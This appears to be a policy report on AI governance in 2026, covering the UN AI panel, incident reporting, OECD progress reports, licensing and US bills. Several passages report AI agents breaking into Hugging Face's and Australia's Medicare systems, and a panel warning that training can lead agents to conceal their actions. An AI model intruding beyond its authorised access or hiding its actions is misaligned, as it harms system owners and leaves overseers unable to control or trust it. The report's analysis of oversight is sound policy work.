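The panel was fairly frank about what it does not know. In the United States, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in jobs exposed to AI fell by roughly 15% relative to other groups, whereas Danish data show almost no effect on jobs, hours or wages. The panel found that AI is lowering the expertise needed to attack with biological weapons, but that the size of the risk remains poorly understood. Passages like these partly answer the fear that a panel of AI experts would only exaggerate.

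The rule against recommending policy was harder to keep. The panel, itself a UN body, came close to giving advice when it suggested the UN as a "promising option" for hosting regular talks between governments, scientists and developers. Guterres, who was not bound by the rule, said at the launch, "My message to governments is simple: do not wait" (UN News, 2026).

Governments had the report when they met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the annual UN meeting that the same resolution created. Governments discuss the panel's findings at the Dialogue, but it cannot oblige anyone to act on them.

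### The first brief and its critics

The panel's first thematic brief, on 21 September, dealt with an incident from that summer in which AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, whose website developers use to share AI models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) summarises the brief. In it, the panel defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system.

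Bengio said researchers had long warned of three conditions that could lead to a loss of control: a misaligned goal (one the developers did not intend), the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. In this incident, all three occurred together outside a laboratory. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it refused to treat the uncertainty as reassuring. It also looked at safeguards from other high-risk fields, including aviation and medicine.

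Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argued in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the panel had blamed the model for a company's failings. In their view, the system did what its developers had built it to do, because OpenAI gave the agents a fixed goal and weak constraints that made harmful shortcuts predictable. They wanted more attention to legal liability and less to the agents' supposed motives, and pointed to a passage in which the panel wrote that agents "willingly" risked losing a reward for the benefit of the group. Dignum had herself sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel.

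Part of this criticism is mistaken. The panel named neglected cybersecurity as the immediate lesson, and it described agents' goals as the result of corporate choices about training and deployment. It also makes no difference to Hugging Face whether an intruding agent had motives in any deep sense. But the critics are right that the choice of subject influences policy. Opening with an agent's misconduct directs governments towards alignment research, while opening with the same company's security practices would direct them towards the courts. IPCC authors have less freedom to choose their subject, because governments agree the outline before the authors start.

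The panel's funding has also raised questions. The General Assembly gave it no budget and encouraged donations, on condition that the UN makes them public. The preliminary report lists Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic organisation, as donors. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it assessed. The IPCC also depends on voluntary contributions, but they come mainly from governments.

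### Speed

The IPCC takes six or seven years to complete a full assessment. According to one study that the UN panel cites, the length of the software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, task length would grow at least a thousandfold in six years (72 months ÷ 7 ≈ 10 doublings, and 2^10 ≈ 1,000). The trend is unlikely to hold exactly, but an assessment on the IPCC's timetable would still describe systems that people had stopped using.

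Even a yearly report is soon out of date, because the same trend implies three- to eightfold growth between editions. In July, the panel reported a best score of 45% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult questions. In November, Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2, although that model could use tools.

Both AI bodies have tried to solve this with shorter publications. Bengio's team published two updates between its annual reports, in October and November 2025. The United Nations describes its panel as a body "designed to move with the technology". The Hugging Face brief came out in the same season as the incident.

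Oweke noted that thematic briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports, and the panel released its first one as an "advance unedited version". The preliminary report also lacked outside review on the IPCC's scale, and the panel presented it as a starting point for wider consultation. Lighter review seems reasonable for an account of one incident, which the panel can correct in the next report. It is riskier when a brief supports a costly decision that governments cannot easily reverse.

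### Evidence inside companies

Climate scientists can measure the atmosphere without anyone's permission. Exxon's own researchers forecast global warming quite accurately from the late 1970s, but the company publicly cast doubt on the science for years afterwards. Doing so delayed action but could not hide the evidence, because universities and public agencies were making the same measurements.

AI researchers are in a weaker position. Companies produced 91% of the notable AI models of 2025, according to the UN panel. Apart from some legally required disclosures, government experts mainly see the test results that developers choose to share. A panel that reviews published research cannot assess the results that developers keep private.

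Suleyman and Schmidt hoped that companies would report to a trusted body before any law required it, and that the body would compile public information if they did not. The UN resolution lets the panel consult outside experts informally, but it does not require companies to answer. Panel members who work at technology firms may know more than they can publish, which makes them useful to the panel but also strengthens the case for strict conflict-of-interest rules.

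Other organisations can supply some of the missing evidence. The AI safety institutes test models directly, and the panel's brief drew on research by METR, which had published its own report on the Hugging Face incident in August. More independent testing would give the panel more to review. But testers also need the companies' cooperation, so an assessment can reduce its dependence on developers but not end it. Some people therefore want an international body with powers of inspection and enforcement.

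### From agreed science to agreed action

The climate record gives some support to optimists. The IPCC's First Assessment Report came out in 1990, and governments agreed the UN climate convention two years later. Its Fifth Assessment Report preceded the Paris Agreement of 2015. The first report said that unequivocal detection of the human effect on the climate was unlikely for at least another decade, so governments began to act well before the science was settled. That precedent helps with the panel's evidence dilemma.

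Decades of agreed IPCC summaries did not, however, persuade governments to cut emissions quickly. The world emitted over 60% more carbon dioxide from fossil fuels in 2023 than in 1990. Emissions might have risen further without the IPCC, but nobody can measure that. Agreement can also lapse, as it did when the United States announced in January 2026 that it was leaving the IPCC, a month before it voted against the AI panel.

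Governments agreed in 1987 to cut the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, while scientists were still establishing what had caused the hole over Antarctica. Few companies made those chemicals, and substitutes seemed likely to become available. Frontier AI also comes from a few companies, but they have no substitute to sell and, like oil producers, have a great deal of money at stake. A better scientific assessment would not change those interests, but it would make it harder for a government to claim that it had not known about a risk.

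The UN will try to turn the panel's findings into agreement in 2027. The panel will present its next annual report at the second Global Dialogue, in New York in May. The meeting's co-chairs will consult governments on "common understandings" about priorities for governing AI, which will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact. The General Assembly may decide in that review whether the panel continues.

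## Incident reporting and progress reports

The UN panel could write its brief on the Hugging Face break-in because the incident had become public. Many industries require incident reports so that experts can learn from what goes wrong, as when an airline tells investigators about an engine fire. In a progress report, a government or company describes how it is keeping its promises. Governments make such reports when they tell a UN committee what they have done for children's rights. The AI texts mention both kinds of report, but only progress reports have led to a working international system.

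### What makes aviation reporting work

In December 1974, a TWA airliner flew into a mountain in Virginia while coming in to land near Washington, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made much the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report near misses in confidence to NASA, which removes their names and publishes the lessons. NASA runs the scheme because pilots did not trust the aviation regulator with these reports. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can generally avoid a penalty, although the protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

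Airlines must report accidents. Under international rules, the country where an accident happens must also notify the other countries concerned, such as the one where the aircraft was built, and open an investigation. The investigators are independent of the airline and look for causes rather than someone to blame. They normally publish their findings, and the authorities that receive their recommendations must reply.

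Each part depends on the others. If pilots had a duty to report but no protection, they would have a reason to hide small mistakes. Their reports would be of little use if nobody investigated them or other airlines never saw the results.

### The incident clauses

| Rule or text | Who reports | To whom | Deadline | Who investigates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation, for comparison | Airlines, pilots and others | Safety authorities | At once for accidents, usually days for lesser events | Independent investigators |
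| Hiroshima code, action 2 | Users and other outsiders | The developer | None | The developer |
| Hiroshima code, action 4 | Developers | Each other, the public and authorities | None | Not stated |
| Seoul Statement of Intent | Not stated | Not stated | None | Not stated |
| Council of Europe convention, Article 25 | Governments | Each other | None | Not stated |

The G7 code has the most detailed wording on incident reporting. Under action 2, developers should watch for incidents and misuse after deployment, and are encouraged to keep records of reported incidents. Under action 4, they should "work towards" reporting incidents to other developers, governments, universities and campaign groups, and share information with public authorities "as appropriate". This reporting should safeguard intellectual property, but the code does not protect employees who report faults.

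Action 2 resembles cybersecurity practice more than aviation practice. It suggests "bounty systems" and prizes for outsiders who find weaknesses, and it uses the phrase "responsible disclosure", the security industry's term for privately telling a system's owner about a flaw before publishing it. Most of this came from the White House commitments. The G7 added the "reporting of incidents" in action 4, but no drafter is on record as taking the idea from aviation.

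Paragraph 2.4 of the Statement of Intent, which the UK government published, lists steps that ten countries and the EU might take together. These "may include" the "monitoring of AI harms and safety incidents". This wording does not oblige anyone to report incidents, since a government can monitor them through news coverage.

Article 25 of the Council of Europe convention requires parties to exchange "relevant and useful information" about AI's significant effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The duty covers risks that arise in private companies and in research, even though the treaty exempts most research from its other rules. Including research is sensible, because some of the most serious incidents of 2026 happened while companies were training or testing models. But governments have to share this information only with one another, "as appropriate", and they can share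 only what they know.

The Bletchley Declaration and the Paris statement have no clause on incidents.

### From a promise to a questionnaire

The G7 made more headway with progress reports, which grew out of the Hiroshima code's promise of "monitoring tools and mechanisms". In 2024, under Italy's presidency, the G7 governments asked the OECD to find ways to monitor how organisations applied the code, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process* (2024). After a pilot, the OECD launched its reporting framework on 7 February 2025, just over fifteen months after the promise.

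Participation is voluntary, and each organisation that joins fills in a questionnaire. CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation* lists the questionnaire's subjects as risk identification, information security, transparency, governance, content authentication, safety research and the advancement of human and global interests. The OECD publishes the answers in full under the organisation's name and does not "review, screen, verify, or redact" them first. These organisations appear on a public list, which the OECD does not regard as an endorsement or certification.

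Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* lists 13 companies that had agreed to take part by the launch. Seven were Japanese, including Fujitsu and NTT, and six were American, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The OECD published the first 19 reports that April, according to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Reporting Framework*. By September there were 20.

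*How are AI developers managing risks?* (Perset and Fialho Esposito, 2025), the OECD's first review, drew on those 20 reports. It found that leading developers were taking significant steps to make their systems more robust and secure, and that many were developing more sophisticated ways to evaluate them, according to Zawya's *OECD report finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers* (2025).

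The reports are weak evidence that the code changed what companies do. Companies wrote their own answers, nobody checked those answers, and a company that neglects safety is less likely to volunteer. The 20 organisations also included advisory firms and educational institutions, so only some of the reports came from developers of advanced AI. Participants told the Japanese ministry that writing a report had benefited them internally, which is plausible because staff who have to describe a procedure in public may find that it needs work.

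The OECD released a second version in May 2026 and presented it at its ministerial meeting on 2 June. The new version mostly replaces open-ended questions with structured ones, which should make the answers easier to compare. It has separate questions for companies that develop models, build applications or deploy them, and it covers AI agents and systemic risks. IT-Online reported that Yasushi Masaki, the OECD's deputy secretary-general, expected the simpler process to help small and medium-sized firms in particular.

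*Unmitigated?* (2026), an analysis of what companies disclose about managing AI risks, found a serious gap in the new questionnaire, which does not ask which risks an organisation faces or which safeguards address each one. A company could therefore describe an impressive risk management process without naming any risks. Companies could report against the 72 categories of practice in an existing framework from NIST, the American standards agency, so closing the gap would not require a new list of safeguards.

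The OECD invited organisations to report by 1 September 2026 for inclusion in its next review. The framework covers incident reporting, so readers can learn how a company says it handles incidents, but it is not a channel for reporting the incidents themselves.

### Reports under the convention

Progress reports are an old tool in human rights and environmental law. Under the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, each country reports to a committee of independent experts. The committee also hears from charities, questions the government's representatives and publishes its criticisms. Under the Paris climate agreement, countries report their emissions and experts review the figures. Neither group of experts can force a government to change its policy, but both can question a government that exaggerates its progress.

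Article 24 of the Council of Europe convention requires each party to report within two years of joining, "and then periodically". The report must describe how the party has applied the treaty to public authorities and how it has dealt with risks from private companies. It goes to the Conference of the Parties, the regular meeting of the states bound by the treaty. The Conference decides on the format and process.

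The two-year deadline resembles the one in the UN conventions on children's rights and disability. The preamble cites both, so the drafters could easily have copied it. But the UN conventions also set the interval between later reports, at five years for children's rights and at most four for disability. Independent experts read those reports, whereas under Article 24 the readers are representatives of other governments. They may be reluctant to criticise a weak report because their own governments must submit reports too.

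Unlike the OECD framework, Article 24 makes reporting compulsory, but it has produced no reports because the treaty is not yet in force. If the treaty took effect in 2027, the EU's first report would be due in 2029.

### The Medicare breach

An incident in Australia shows how little the incident clauses demand. In June 2026, OpenAI asked an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian agency, it turned to a statistics website for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it broke into the site and retrieved public and non-public data, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which is based on emails and texts that the government later gave to parliament.

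OpenAI found the breach in August while reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public. OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence that the model had reached patient records, personal information or passwords.

| Stage | Time taken | Reason for the delay |
|---|---|---|
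| From the breach to OpenAI's internal record of it | Up to 54 days | OpenAI had not noticed it |
| From that record to the email | At least 29 days | OpenAI wanted to finish investigating |
| From the email to its first reading | About 36 hours | Staff checked the inbox once a day |
| From the email to the prime minister's office and the national cyber coordinator | Nine days | Staff first checked that the flaw was real, and agencies were slow to pass on the news |

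OpenAI explained the second delay by saying it had aimed to give agencies a detailed account once its investigation was complete, as Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reported. The company accepted that it should have shared its early findings sooner, and apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Nobody knows the cause of an airline accident on the first day either, so airlines send a short notice immediately and add the details later.

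The email also followed cybersecurity customs. OpenAI described a "security vulnerability" and offered supporting evidence, as a helpful researcher would after finding a flaw. But OpenAI's own agent had used the flaw to break in, and an inbox for tips from the public was a poor place to report that.

### Who had to tell Australia

None of the international texts required earlier notice. Action 2 of the Hiroshima code concerns incidents after deployment, and OpenAI had not deployed this agent. Action 4 fits the case better because it applies throughout a system's life, covers "unintended capabilities", and calls for developers to share information with public authorities. But it is voluntary and has no deadline, so a company that wrote in September could claim to have followed it.

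Australia and the United States had joined the Seoul Statement of Intent, which creates no duty for companies. The Council of Europe convention was not in force, and Australia had not signed it. Even if both countries had been parties, Article 25 would have applied to the American government, and that government would first have had to learn of the breach. The companies' Seoul commitments mention sharing information with their home governments, but not with a foreign government whose computers a model has attacked.

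Binding laws elsewhere would probably not have helped either. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to the Commission without undue delay. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. A breach that hurt nobody might not meet either law's definition of an incident, and neither law requires the developer to warn a victim in Australia.

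Nuclear law has a closer model. The Soviet government did not publicly announce the Chernobyl accident of April 1986 for two days, and by then Swedish monitors had detected the radiation. Five months later, governments agreed a convention that requires a country to notify others "forthwith" of a nuclear accident that could spread radiation into their territory. No AI text requires equivalent notice when an AI agent breaks into computers abroad.

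Australia now plans its own rule. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found the timing and method of OpenAI's first disclosure "inadequate". It recommended that the government consider mandatory reporting, with deadlines, of AI safety incidents, including misaligned behaviour. A reporting duty works only if someone is ready to receive the reports, and the review also faulted the government's procedures, which worked well for attacks by malicious hackers but were not designed for an incident of this kind.

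Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that in November the Australian government accepted all the recommendations and announced a regulator with power to penalise companies that fail to notify it "rapidly" of cyber incidents. The government intends to legislate in 2027. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the direct effects of the breach "minor" but warned that a similar incident elsewhere could be more serious. Near misses in aviation are reported for the same reason.

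The review also proposed making it a criminal offence for a company to fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harmful conduct by its model. This might make companies more careful, but it would also give their lawyers a reason to hold back early warnings. Aviation regulators penalise airlines that hide accidents but spare pilots who admit honest mistakes. Australia could similarly treat prompt reporting as a reason for leniency.

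### Whether older methods suit AI agents

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI looked at practices from other high-risk fields in its September 2026 brief on the Hugging Face break-in. "We are not starting from zero," said panel member Qinghua Lu, who pointed to incident reporting, independent scrutiny and layers of safeguards in aviation, medicine and cybersecurity. Lu thought people would need to adapt these practices and develop new ones, because the existing ones may not be enough as agents become more capable, more autonomous and harder to monitor.

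The Medicare breach supports Lu's caution. A flight crew usually knows when something has gone wrong, and the aircraft carries recorders that show investigators what happened. At OpenAI, nobody noticed the breach for weeks, possibly as many as 54 of the 83 days before the email. The panel also warned that current training methods can lead agents to conceal their actions, which a faulty engine cannot do.

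A duty to report incidents would need to come with a duty to keep records that an AI agent cannot alter and to search those records regularly. Otherwise, a deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident would give companies a reason not to look for incidents.

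## Licensing, proof of safety and pauses

Incident reports can prevent accidents only after the first one has happened. When a first accident could be very bad, governments often hold an activity back until somebody has shown that it is safe enough. Under licensing, an activity may not legally begin until a public authority gives permission. A duty to prove safety puts the burden of proof on the company, so its product stays off the market if the evidence is unclear. A pause stops an activity for a set time or until some condition is met, while a ban has no planned end.

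People proposed licensing, proof of safety and pauses for AI in 2023, and participants at Bletchley discussed most of these ideas. Very little of this reached the agreed texts. In late 2026 the ideas are back, mainly in American bills and in companies' own rules.

### Reactors, oil platforms and altered genes

In Britain, nobody may install or run a nuclear reactor without a site licence. The licence has 36 standard conditions, and the regulator can require its approval for each later stage. Hinkley Point C, a power station in Somerset, received its licence in 2012, but the builders needed further consent before they poured concrete for the first reactor's foundations in 2018. Approving a project in stages lets a regulator object while a fault is still fairly cheap to fix.

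Medicines law works in stages too. An American company that wants to try a new drug on people must send its plans to the FDA and wait 30 days, during which the agency can halt the trial. The company needs separate approval to sell the drug.

The burden of proof matters most when evidence is incomplete. In 1989, after ten years of work, the US Environmental Protection Agency banned most asbestos products. A court threw out most of the ban two years later because the agency had not shown that a less burdensome rule would fail. If the manufacturers had been required to prove that asbestos was safe, they would almost certainly have lost.

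Companies usually meet this burden by writing a safety case, as nuclear operators do. Britain extended the practice to offshore oil after explosions destroyed the Piper Alpha platform in July 1988 and killed 167 people. A government inspector had visited the platform the month before. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the inquiry, concluded that operators should have to demonstrate safety themselves, as onshore chemical plants already did. Since the 1990s, operators have needed the regulator to accept their safety case before running a platform in British waters.

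The classic pause began in July 1974, when American biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. One worry was that the experiments might give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics. In February 1975, scientists met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with rules that required stricter containment for experiments they judged more dangerous and still ruled out the most hazardous ones. The next year the US National Institutes of Health made similar rules a condition of its grants, then relaxed them from the late 1970s as the feared harms failed to appear.

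The pause lasted about seven months, and as far as anyone knows, scientists kept to it. It covered a short list of experiments in a few laboratories, most of which depended on public money. Nobody was yet making large profits from the technique.

### The proposals of 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed, but no leading developer stopped. The letter cited precedents from biology, giving human cloning and gain-of-function research, which can make germs more dangerous, as examples of technologies that society had already paused.

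The best-known proposal for licensing AI came on 16 May 2023, when Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, testified before a US Senate subcommittee. He proposed an agency that would license any AI effort "above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke the licence. The agency would also write safety standards, including tests for dangerous abilities such as self-replication, and independent experts would audit compliance. Altman said he did not want to burden small companies or open-source projects.

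The other two witnesses disagreed with each other. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, asked for a safety review like the FDA's before a model is widely released. Christina Montgomery of IBM wanted governments to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself.

Markus Anderljung and more than twenty co-authors, some of them at AI companies, made the academic case that July in *Frontier AI Regulation*. The paper argues that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, that developers struggle to stop people misusing a released model, and that models spread quickly once someone publishes, steals or copies them. It concludes that governments would need safety standards, a way to see what developers were doing, and a means of enforcement, such as licences or penalties imposed by a supervisor. It notes that governments already license air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing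 and banking, so this borrowing is also documented.

In September, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a framework that included licences for advanced general-purpose models. Weeks before the Bletchley summit, licensing had the support of a senator from each major American party and the head of a leading AI company.

### How the ideas fell away at Bletchley

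Licensing was on the agenda of Bletchley's roundtable 6, on national policy, but does not appear in the notes of the discussion. The closest point in the notes is that regulation can drive innovation, with product safety laws and "sandboxes" (supervised spaces for trying things out) as examples.

Roundtable 3, chaired by Singapore's minister Josephine Teo, dealt with loss of control. According to the UK government, its participants thought that greater restrictions on some aspects of frontier AI development, or "potentially even a pause", might be suitable. People could enjoy the benefits of existing AI while researchers worked on safety. But the participants warned that a pause would depend on governments' ability to stop "bad actors" from getting round it. They also agreed that the models available then posed no existential risk, which probably made a pause easier to put off.

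Scientists at roundtable 8, chaired by Angela McLean, the British government's chief scientific adviser, concluded that "the burden of proof on safety should remain with the vendors of AI". Despite the word "remain", no general law had placed that burden on vendors. The scientists proposed that scientists design the tests vendors would use to demonstrate safety to policymakers. They also wanted "non-removable off switches".

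The chair's summary of the whole summit, which the UK government published, has the strongest version of the proof-of-safety idea. In some circumstances, governments might presume that a model was dangerous until someone had proved it safe, so it would have to pass "gates" before deployment. The presumption could cover only models above certain capability thresholds, or the current generation too. The broader option would have been drastic, because millions of people were already using GPT-4.

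The summary does not specify who would operate the gates. Gates run by a public authority would amount to licensing, while gates that a developer could open on its own judgment would be closer to the safety frameworks that some companies were already writing. Related suggestions were that governments could test models early in training and set standards for how often a machine may "fail or surprise".

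The Bletchley Declaration includes none of this and instead recommends a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation. Rishi Sunak had said the week before that Britain would not rush to regulate. Participants deferred these requirements to the summits in Korea and France. In Seoul, companies agreed to a more limited version, promising not to deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below a threshold. The Paris statement has no equivalent.

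### What stayed in the texts

The Hiroshima code does include a prohibition of sorts. It states that organisations should not develop or deploy advanced AI in ways that undermine democratic values, facilitate terrorism or "pose substantial risks to safety, security and human rights", among other harms, and that doing so is "not acceptable".

This is firm language, and it covers development as well as release. But the G7 made the whole code voluntary, and developers decide for themselves whether a risk is substantial. The code is also inconsistent, because its section on testing rules out only "unreasonable" risks, and a substantial risk can be reasonable if the benefits are large enough, as in surgery. The phrase "not acceptable" resembles the "unacceptable risk" category in the EU's AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in 2021, but no drafter is on record as having taken it from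 there.

Article 16(4) of the Council of Europe's convention is more precise. It requires each party to assess whether a moratorium, a ban or some other step is needed for uses of AI that the party considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

The article requires an assessment but leaves the outcome open. A government could study live facial recognition by police, decide that it was compatible with human rights, and do nothing more. If it found the use incompatible, it could still choose "other appropriate measures", such as tighter rules, over a pause or ban. Still, this is the only place in the texts where a pause or ban appears in treaty language. Once the convention is in force, a campaign group could fairly ask a government to show that it had made the assessment. However, the convention's exemptions for defence and national security would cover many of the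 most controversial uses.

### Banning a use and licensing a model

Banning one use of a product leaves the product itself legal. Many countries forbid drivers to hold a phone at the wheel, but nobody needs a licence to make phones. The EU's AI Act takes this approach to "social scoring", in which an authority or company ranks people by their behaviour and then treats some of them unfairly in unrelated matters. The Act bans that practice, but the same model could still legally be used to sort a shop's invoices.

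A licence would cover a model before anyone had chosen a use for it. This makes little sense for social scoring, where the harm comes from what an identifiable organisation does and a court can order it to stop. Licensing makes more sense for a model that could help someone build a biological weapon. Building one is already illegal almost everywhere, and a person willing to commit mass murder will not obey another ban. Those who decide whether to release the model, and with what safeguards, are best placed to prevent the harm.

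The two tools therefore suit different dangers, and Article 16(4) is not a weaker form of licensing. It belongs to human rights law, which mainly addresses what governments and companies openly do to people. The Bletchley gates dealt with what a model might enable criminals to do, or might do without anyone's permission.

### The case for licensing

The case for licensing frontier models rests on four claims: the models could cause severe harm, someone could detect the danger in advance, a competent regulator could judge it, and the cost of licensing would be bearable. There are serious objections to each claim.

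Licensing is burdensome, so governments mostly keep it for activities that could cause harm too severe for compensation afterwards to be enough. The evidence that frontier AI belongs in this group is stronger than in 2023. OpenAI has rated its own models "Critical" for cyber capability, and AI agents have broken into the systems of Hugging Face and of Australia's Medicare. But neither break-in is known to have hurt anyone, and the biological risk is still uncertain.

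Governments have usually waited for deaths before requiring licences. The United States passed its 1938 drug law after a medicine killed more than 100 people. Britain began licensing nuclear sites in 1959, two years after a reactor fire at Windscale. Supporters of AI licensing are asking legislators to act sooner than they did in either case. Acting sooner is reasonable if the first disaster could be very large, but politically difficult.

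A regulator can refuse a dangerous model only if tests reveal the danger before release. Tests can now show that a model is able to break into a hardened network, though a model may hide what it can do. Participants in roundtable 2 at Bletchley pointed out that people connect models to other systems after release, and that the possible combinations are too many to check beforehand.

Timing is a bigger problem. The agents that broke into Hugging Face and Medicare were in testing or internal use, so a licence to release a model would have come too late. To prevent such incidents, a licence would have to cover training or internal use, much as a nuclear licence covers construction. That would bring officials into a company's daily research, a much larger step than checking a finished product.

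A licensing authority needs a standard to apply. Participants at Bletchley agreed that governments should set common safety standards that scientists could measure, but three years later nobody has agreed on any. Without a standard, a developer cannot know what it has to prove, and officials could refuse a model because they disliked the company's politics or owner.

The authority also needs staff with enough technical knowledge to assess the product themselves. The US Federal Aviation Administration had decades of experience, yet it delegated much of the certification work on the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing employees. Two of the aircraft crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people. An AI regulator would face a wider gap in knowledge and pay between its staff and those of the companies it regulates. Britain's AI Security Institute has shown that a government can recruit capable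 testers, but it has never had to decide whether a model's benefits justify its risks.

**Bearable delay.** The FDA aims to complete a standard review of a new drug in about ten months. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and its improved successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, about ten weeks later. A ten-month review would have delayed the first model's release until long after the second was ready.

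Delay can also harm people. The FDA did not approve propranolol, a heart drug, for treating high blood pressure until 1976, years after British doctors had begun using it that way. But its reviewer Frances Kelsey also held up thalidomide from 1960 because she was not satisfied that it was safe. Elsewhere, thalidomide caused severe birth defects in around 10,000 children. The victims of a bad approval are much easier to identify than those of a slow one, so regulators tend towards caution.

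Licensing also favours companies already in the market, because a licence costs roughly the same for a small company as for a large one. Critics suspected in 2023 that this was why Altman liked the idea. Lawmakers can reduce the problem by exempting small developers. In the July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, the duties depend on size, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. A developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish reports on its models and report incidents. Only a developer that also has $50 million in revenue and has spent $1 billion on AI development over three years must register, publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit. Companies of that size can afford to comply, but a cheaper model that falls outside these rules could also be dangerous.

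The hardest case is an open model, whose weights anyone can download. According to the notes of roundtable 2, nobody can withdraw such a model once it is released. A mistake would therefore be permanent, which strengthens the case for checking the model before release. But users can remove an open model's safeguards, so its developer might never be able to prove it safe, and a strict burden of proof would amount to a ban on open release. Researchers and small firms would then lose models they rely on, including those they use to check how models work.

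A national licence would not bind foreign developers either. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in June 2023 that licensing was neither feasible nor effective, because training costs keep falling and models spread. They preferred to strengthen the defences of potential targets of attack. That is good advice for hospitals and banks in any case, but it is harder to see how a city could defend itself against a new pathogen in time.

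Together, these objections count heavily against a general licence for AI but much less against a narrow one. A narrow licence would cover a handful of the most expensive models, including their internal use, and set a short deadline for decisions, though it would still need a standard.

### Washington's return to approval before release

According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report by the Washington think tank CSIS, OpenAI openly advocated licensing in 2023, but the US government then became more worried about overregulation and opposed attempts by American states to regulate frontier AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also changed his position. In May 2025 he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for America's lead.

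US policy changed direction again on 2 June 2026, when President Donald Trump signed an executive order that lets the government examine the most advanced models for up to a month before release if the developer agrees. He had postponed an earlier signing because he feared that a similar policy could weaken America's technological lead (Newsday, 2026). Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reports that the earlier version allowed 90 days.

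PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) compares the order with a Biden administration rule that Trump had revoked on his first day back in office. Biden's rule required developers to report their safety tests to the government but gave officials no power to refuse a release. Neither policy was a licensing system. The FDA also has 30 days to consider a new drug trial, but it can stop the trial.

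Outsiders cannot easily tell how voluntary the reviews are in practice, because the government has kept the framework for them confidential. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to publish the framework. A week later, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, urged the Senate to let the government, rather than the companies, set binding safety standards.

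Congress has produced a run of proposals since July. Most would let the government stop a model. Only one would require its permission.

| Measure | Check before release | Who could stop a model | If the government does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order, June 2026 | Voluntary review of up to 30 days | The developer | The release goes ahead |
| AI Kill Switch Act, July | None described; developers must be able to shut models down | Department of Homeland Security, in certain emergencies | The model stays available |
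| FRONTIER Act, as revised | Independent verification organisations, with no binding federal standards | The government, if the model is dangerous | The release goes ahead |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Government evaluators, applying government standards | The Commerce Secretary | The release goes ahead if the model meets the standards |
| MONITOR Act, December | Independent verification organisations | The regulator, by withholding approval | The model stays unreleased |

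The AI Kill Switch Act would require off switches like those scientists wanted at Bletchley. Developers of the most powerful systems would have to keep the technical ability to "throttle, suspend, or shut them down", according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). An off switch could work for a model that runs on the company's own computers, but it would not work for copies that other people have downloaded.

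In the Senate, the Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating another bill. It would require developers to aim to prevent catastrophic risks when designing their products, and it would let the government block certain unsafe models. A company could challenge such a decision in federal court, according to a Reuters report relayed in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The negotiators had published no text by mid-September and were still arguing about who should run the safety tests.

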